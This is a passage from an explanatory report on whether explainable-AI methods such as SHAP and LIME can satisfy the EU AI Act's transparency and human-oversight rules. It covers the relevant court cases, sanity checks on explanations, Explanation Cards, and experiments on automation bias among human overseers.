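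SHAP had the highest overall score for every provision: 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14 (the average of 0.88 for faithfulness and 0.80 for robustness), 0.80 for Article 86 and 0.76 for Article 11. The same formula applied to LIME's ratings gives only 0.30 for Articles 13 and 14, mainly because LIME's explanations change from run to run and are easy to manipulate.

These scores can help a provider who has already decided to use XAI, but they do not show that the provider must use it. Sovrano and colleagues assume that the law implicitly requires XAI, and they compare only post-hoc methods. They did not rate an interpretable model used in place of the black box, or good documentation without XAI. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The ranking stayed the same when they raised or lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this did not test the ratings themselves, which depend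 on judgement.

Adding an XAI tool also creates legal work. Gyevnar and colleagues argued that authorities should assess the tool and the AI system together, since an incorrect explanation may do more harm than none. They asked whether a provider that updates only the tool would have to repeat the assessment of the whole system. If so, providers might keep an outdated tool to avoid reassessment.

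### Standards, guidelines and court cases

A harmonised standard could settle much of this in practice. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. While it remains a draft, following it does not give providers the presumption of conformity.

If the final standard accepts error rates and training for overseers as sufficient, most providers will have little legal reason to add local explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues feared that industry influence would lead the standards bodies to favour transparency that demonstrates compliance over transparency that helps users. They also doubted that these bodies had the expertise to judge effects on human rights.

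The Commission could clarify the matter sooner, because Article 96 of the Act requires it to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the rules on transparency and oversight. In 2023, Maxwell and Dumas asked for guidance on when local explanations are necessary and what makes them meaningful. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification address the separate question of which systems are high-risk. Guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, however.

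The Sofia District Court has referred questions about Article 86 to the Court of Justice in two cases. In the first, a mobile phone company is suing a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the customer argues that Article 86 covers the automatic calculation of the charges. The court referred 17 questions, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), including whether a court may demand the source code and the "black box data". This is not a promising case for a ruling on explanations, because Annex III does not list telephone billing.

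The Sofia court made another request in July 2025, in a case between the same parties. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records that the Court of Justice rejected the request that December as manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information.

The other case that raises Article 86 is a dispute between two insurers in which an expert witness used software to prepare a report. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists it as pending. The Sofia court asks whether the expert must fully explain the algorithm, or whether it is enough that he checked the result against his own professional knowledge. If checking is enough, a deployer could satisfy Article 86 without explaining the model, which would strongly support HUMAINT's reading. If the expert must account for every calculation, EU Law Radar expects that courts could hardly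 use proprietary software, because no vendor would disclose that much.

The Court may not decide this question. Annex III covers AI that assists judicial authorities, which, read literally, do not include court-appointed experts. The relevant rules also do not yet apply, and the Sofia court itself asked whether it could still seek an interpretation of them. In May 2026, Smith wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither the telephone case nor the insurance case could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86.

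## Whether explanations are reliable and help human overseers

An explanation helps an overseer only if it describes the model correctly and the overseer uses it well. Research gives reasons to doubt both. *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, by Panigutti and colleagues, describes the limitations of XAI techniques as of 2023. It cites studies of saliency maps that failed basic checks, explanations that changed after tiny changes to the input, weak methods of evaluating explanations, and users who trusted explanations too much.

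Newer work by Günther and colleagues makes some of these problems more precise. It builds on a 2025 mathematical proof, to which several of them contributed, that scores dividing an output among its features, as SHAP's do, carry information only about sufficiently simple models. The scores are therefore least dependable for the complex models that most need explaining. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) argues in its white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) that XAI is useful for making discoveries in research and improving models in industry, but that it is questionable whether anyone can rely on it to assess AI products or protect consumers.

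### Checking that an explanation depends on the model

A saliency map is supposed to show which parts of an image influenced the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised a simple way to check this. Everything an image model has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with random weights recognises nothing, so a map that reflects what the model learned should look very different once the weights are random. The check has three steps:

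1. Make a saliency map for one image with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.
3. Make a new map after each replacement and measure how similar it is to the original.

Some methods passed, including the simplest, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Others failed, including guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp pictures. Its maps barely changed after the researchers randomised the model's upper layers. The maps had looked convincing because they traced the object's outlines, but a program that only detects edges does that too. On a chest X-ray, such a map could outline a lung whether or not the model had learned anything about disease.

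The problem extends beyond images. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Sebastian Bordt and three colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer records to 96 per cent accuracy. They also trained a version on random labels, so that it could learn nothing true about cancer. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart.

Checks of this kind can rule out a bad method, and a provider can easily run them and include the results in the technical documentation. However, they cannot show that a method that passes is correct, because the provider would need to know the right explanation in advance, and a complicated model may not have a single right explanation.

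### One output, several explanations

There is no mathematically unique way to measure how much each feature of a complicated function contributed to one output, so every method must make assumptions. LIME uses the model's behaviour close to the case being explained, while SHAP compares that case with a reference population. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one prediction about one person, with the same model and data, and obtained four clearly different explanations. One method attributed a large share of the prediction to the first feature, while another attributed the most to the ninth.

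Even a single method can give different explanations. SHAP takes its name from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. In its simplest form, the calculation starts from a baseline case, changes the features one at a time to their actual values, and records how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the features and averages the results.

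A hypothetical proctoring system flags a student (output 1) only if the student's gaze wanders and the microphone picks up a second voice. Otherwise, it outputs 0. It has flagged a student who meets both conditions. The table shows how responsibility for the flag is divided between the two conditions under two different baselines.

| Baseline | Order of changes | Share of gaze | Share of voice |
|---|---|---|---|
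| Steady gaze, no voice | Gaze, then voice | 0 | 1 |
| Steady gaze, no voice | Voice, then gaze | 1 | 0 |
| Steady gaze, no voice | Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wandering gaze, no voice | Gaze, then voice | 0 | 1 |
| Wandering gaze, no voice | Voice, then gaze | 0 | 1 |
| Wandering gaze, no voice | Average | 0 | 1 |

The student's output is 1 and each baseline's output is 0, so the shares must sum to 1, which they do in both cases (0.5 + 0.5 and 0 + 1). With the second baseline, gaze gets a share of 0 because the baseline student was also looking away. An instructor who sees the zero may conclude that gaze was irrelevant, but the system would not have flagged the student if their gaze had been steady.

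In practice SHAP averages over many baselines, which together form the reference dataset. If half the reference students look away and half do not, and none has a second voice in the room, gaze gets 0.25 and voice 0.75. The provider could defend using all students or only those the system did not flag, and the choice would change the explanation the instructor reads. Bordt and colleagues give a similar example with two population groups, in which changing the reference dataset moves almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

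Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that a random forest and a linear model gave the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but their SHAP values could differ even when the predictions agreed. With a common type of black-box model trained on German credit records, each applicant had more than 100 counterfactual explanations. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked under one model also worked under another.

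Bordt and colleagues think explanations can still be useful. When the parties share a goal, as when developers are looking for a fault or a company is building a diagnostic tool with doctors, several different explanations may each be informative. Problems arise when interests conflict. A bank that has refused a loan can choose the explanation that is hardest to contest, and the applicant has no good argument that another would be more correct. Providers can also manipulate explanations.

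According to Bordt and colleagues, an inspector who can run test cases on the system does better to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. For example, she could compare refusal rates between groups on a dataset she chooses. This supports the emphasis on testing and documentation that HUMAINT found in the 2021 proposal, at least where an authority does the checking. An applicant who asks for an explanation under Article 86 of the 2024 Act is in a weaker position, because she has only one decision to examine and usually no access to the model.

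An overseer's position under Article 14 is somewhere between the two. The overseer and the provider both want the system to work, but the provider also wants to sell it and decides which explanations the overseer sees.

### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues propose Explanation Cards, which accompany individual explanations and set out what people can and cannot conclude from them. The JRC's AI Cards, by contrast, describe a whole system. For an Explanation Card, the provider runs extra tests on the model around the case in question and translates the results into plain statements.

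The loan applicant who needs a balance of $14,000 shows why this might help. She plans to save for two years and apply again. She assumes, though the bank never said so, that saving more than $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. She may also suppose that people in similar circumstances would get similar advice. With a random forest, all of these assumptions can be false. For example, she might get the loan with a balance of $14,000 but not with $15,000.

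The example card comes from their German credit tree. Its advice to an applicant without savings is to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. According to the card, any larger amount will also do, as long as he does not open a checking account. His housing and other credits make no difference, while a new job or another dependant could change the result. An applicant can plan with this information. But the tree is an interpretable model, so this card is little evidence of how useful a card for a large neural network would be.

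In the second example, a doctor wants to understand a prediction of heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22, meaning that age lowers the predicted risk. Most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and the values rise among older patients. The doctor might infer that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. But Günther and colleagues show a case in which the SHAP values for age rise while the prediction falls when they increase the patient's age and hold everything else fixed. This can happen because changing the age can also change the SHAP values for other features, such as chest pain during exercise, which also count towards the prediction.

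To detect this, the card varies the age of each of the 50 most similar patients and records how the prediction changes. It plots the largest and smallest changes as a band around the SHAP values. The doctor can treat the plot as a fair guide to the effect of age near this patient if the band is narrow, but not if it is wide.

A mathematical guarantee supports the idea. If, among similar patients, each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own feature, so that the variance due to the other features is at most ε, then a sum of separate effects, one for each of the d features, reproduces the model for those patients with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and an ε of 0.0001, the limit is 0.01, or a typical error of up to 0.1. That is quite large for a risk score between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is very small or there are few features.

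Günther and colleagues argue that the cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the Act as amended in 2026, especially the items on explaining and interpreting outputs. A deployer could also use them to give someone an explanation required under Article 86. The proposal sensibly puts the burden on the provider, who can examine the model, rather than on the doctor, who cannot. But nobody has yet shown that the cards prevent misunderstandings. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work and acknowledge that the SHAP card is rather technical. An instructor with several alarms on her screen may also not have time to read a card.

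### What people do with explanations and advice

Before she co-wrote the 2023 paper, Panigutti had studied how people respond to explanations in an experiment that was not part of HUMAINT. She and three colleagues published it in 2022, when she was a researcher at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa. Doctors, nurses and healthcare assistants received advice from a clinical decision support system, with or without an explanation, and the researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice.

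The measure, called the weight of advice, is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If a nurse puts a patient's risk at 30 per cent, the system estimates 70 and she revises her estimate to 50, the weight is 20/40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight of advice was higher when the system explained its advice.

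This result is good for human oversight under Article 14 only if the system is right and the explanation has corrected a nurse who was too sceptical. If the system is wrong, the explanation has made automation bias worse. The weight of advice is the same in both cases, so the experiment shows that explanations can persuade medical staff, but not that they help staff notice bad advice, as an overseer must.

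In January 2025, the JRC announced the results of a larger experiment by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues, including Isabelle Hupont, who had worked on HUMAINT's documentation tools. The researchers recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system discriminated, and another was designed to be fair.

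Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. When they used the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

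These participants could reject a recommendation, as Article 14(4)(d) requires, but this made little difference. One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A woman whom the system ranks below a man may simply have less experience, so detecting bias requires comparing many rankings. The provider can do that before sale and the deployer during use, but an overseer who handles one application at a time usually cannot. The experiment compared two recommenders and did not test the effect of explanations. An explanation might have exposed the bias by listing gender as an important feature. But it might have listed a career break, which sounds like a legitimate reason even though using it can disadvantage women.

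### Why oversight is hard to test

Neither experiment measured whether explanations help people catch a system's mistakes. Langer and colleagues suggest controlled experiments to compare ways of explaining a system. Such experiments have to count unnecessary overrides as well as missed faults, since someone who rejects every output will catch every fault.

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and that overriding a wrong output corrects it while overriding a right one makes it wrong. Without explanations, she overrides 6 wrong outputs and 18 right ones, which leaves 22 bad decisions (4 missed wrong outputs and 18 needless changes). With explanations, she trusts the system more and overrides 4 wrong outputs and 5 right ones. This leaves 11 bad decisions, but she now misses 6 wrong outputs instead of 4. Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or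 minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the missed outputs are the dangerous ones, the explanations have made oversight worse, even though a company would probably count the drop in bad decisions as a success.

A test can also contain too few faults to measure an overseer's detection rate precisely. If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, a session with 500 outputs will contain about ten faults. An overseer who catches eight of them has a detection rate of 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. Researchers could plant more faults, but overseers who keep finding them may become more alert than they would be at work.

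Some of the goals are also hard to define. Langer and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so researchers may disagree about which outputs an overseer should have corrected. Article 14(4)(b) requires awareness of automation bias, but a training certificate is poor evidence of awareness because it is a state of mind. The work also varies by system. Supervising an automated vehicle takes sustained attention, while supervising a hiring system may take training in ethical reasoning.

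The Act offers little help in judging whether explanations are reliable or help human overseers. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) criticised the text that the European Parliament endorsed in March 2024 for setting no tangible thresholds for transparency, which left companies to guess whether their models would comply. Article 14 does contain one precise rule for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses. An auditor can easily check that two people signed, but it is much harder to establish whether the second person actually examined the match.

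Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist for every system and an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but it could miss the kind of failure that the JRC found. A bank could show that its loan officers had received training and were free to reject any recommendation, and the auditor would then have no reason to order an experiment. The approach would work better if experiments were also compulsory for systems whose faults are hard to see in individual cases, such as hiring and lending systems. It would still be unclear how often to repeat the experiments, because a software update or a change of staff can make the old results obsolete.
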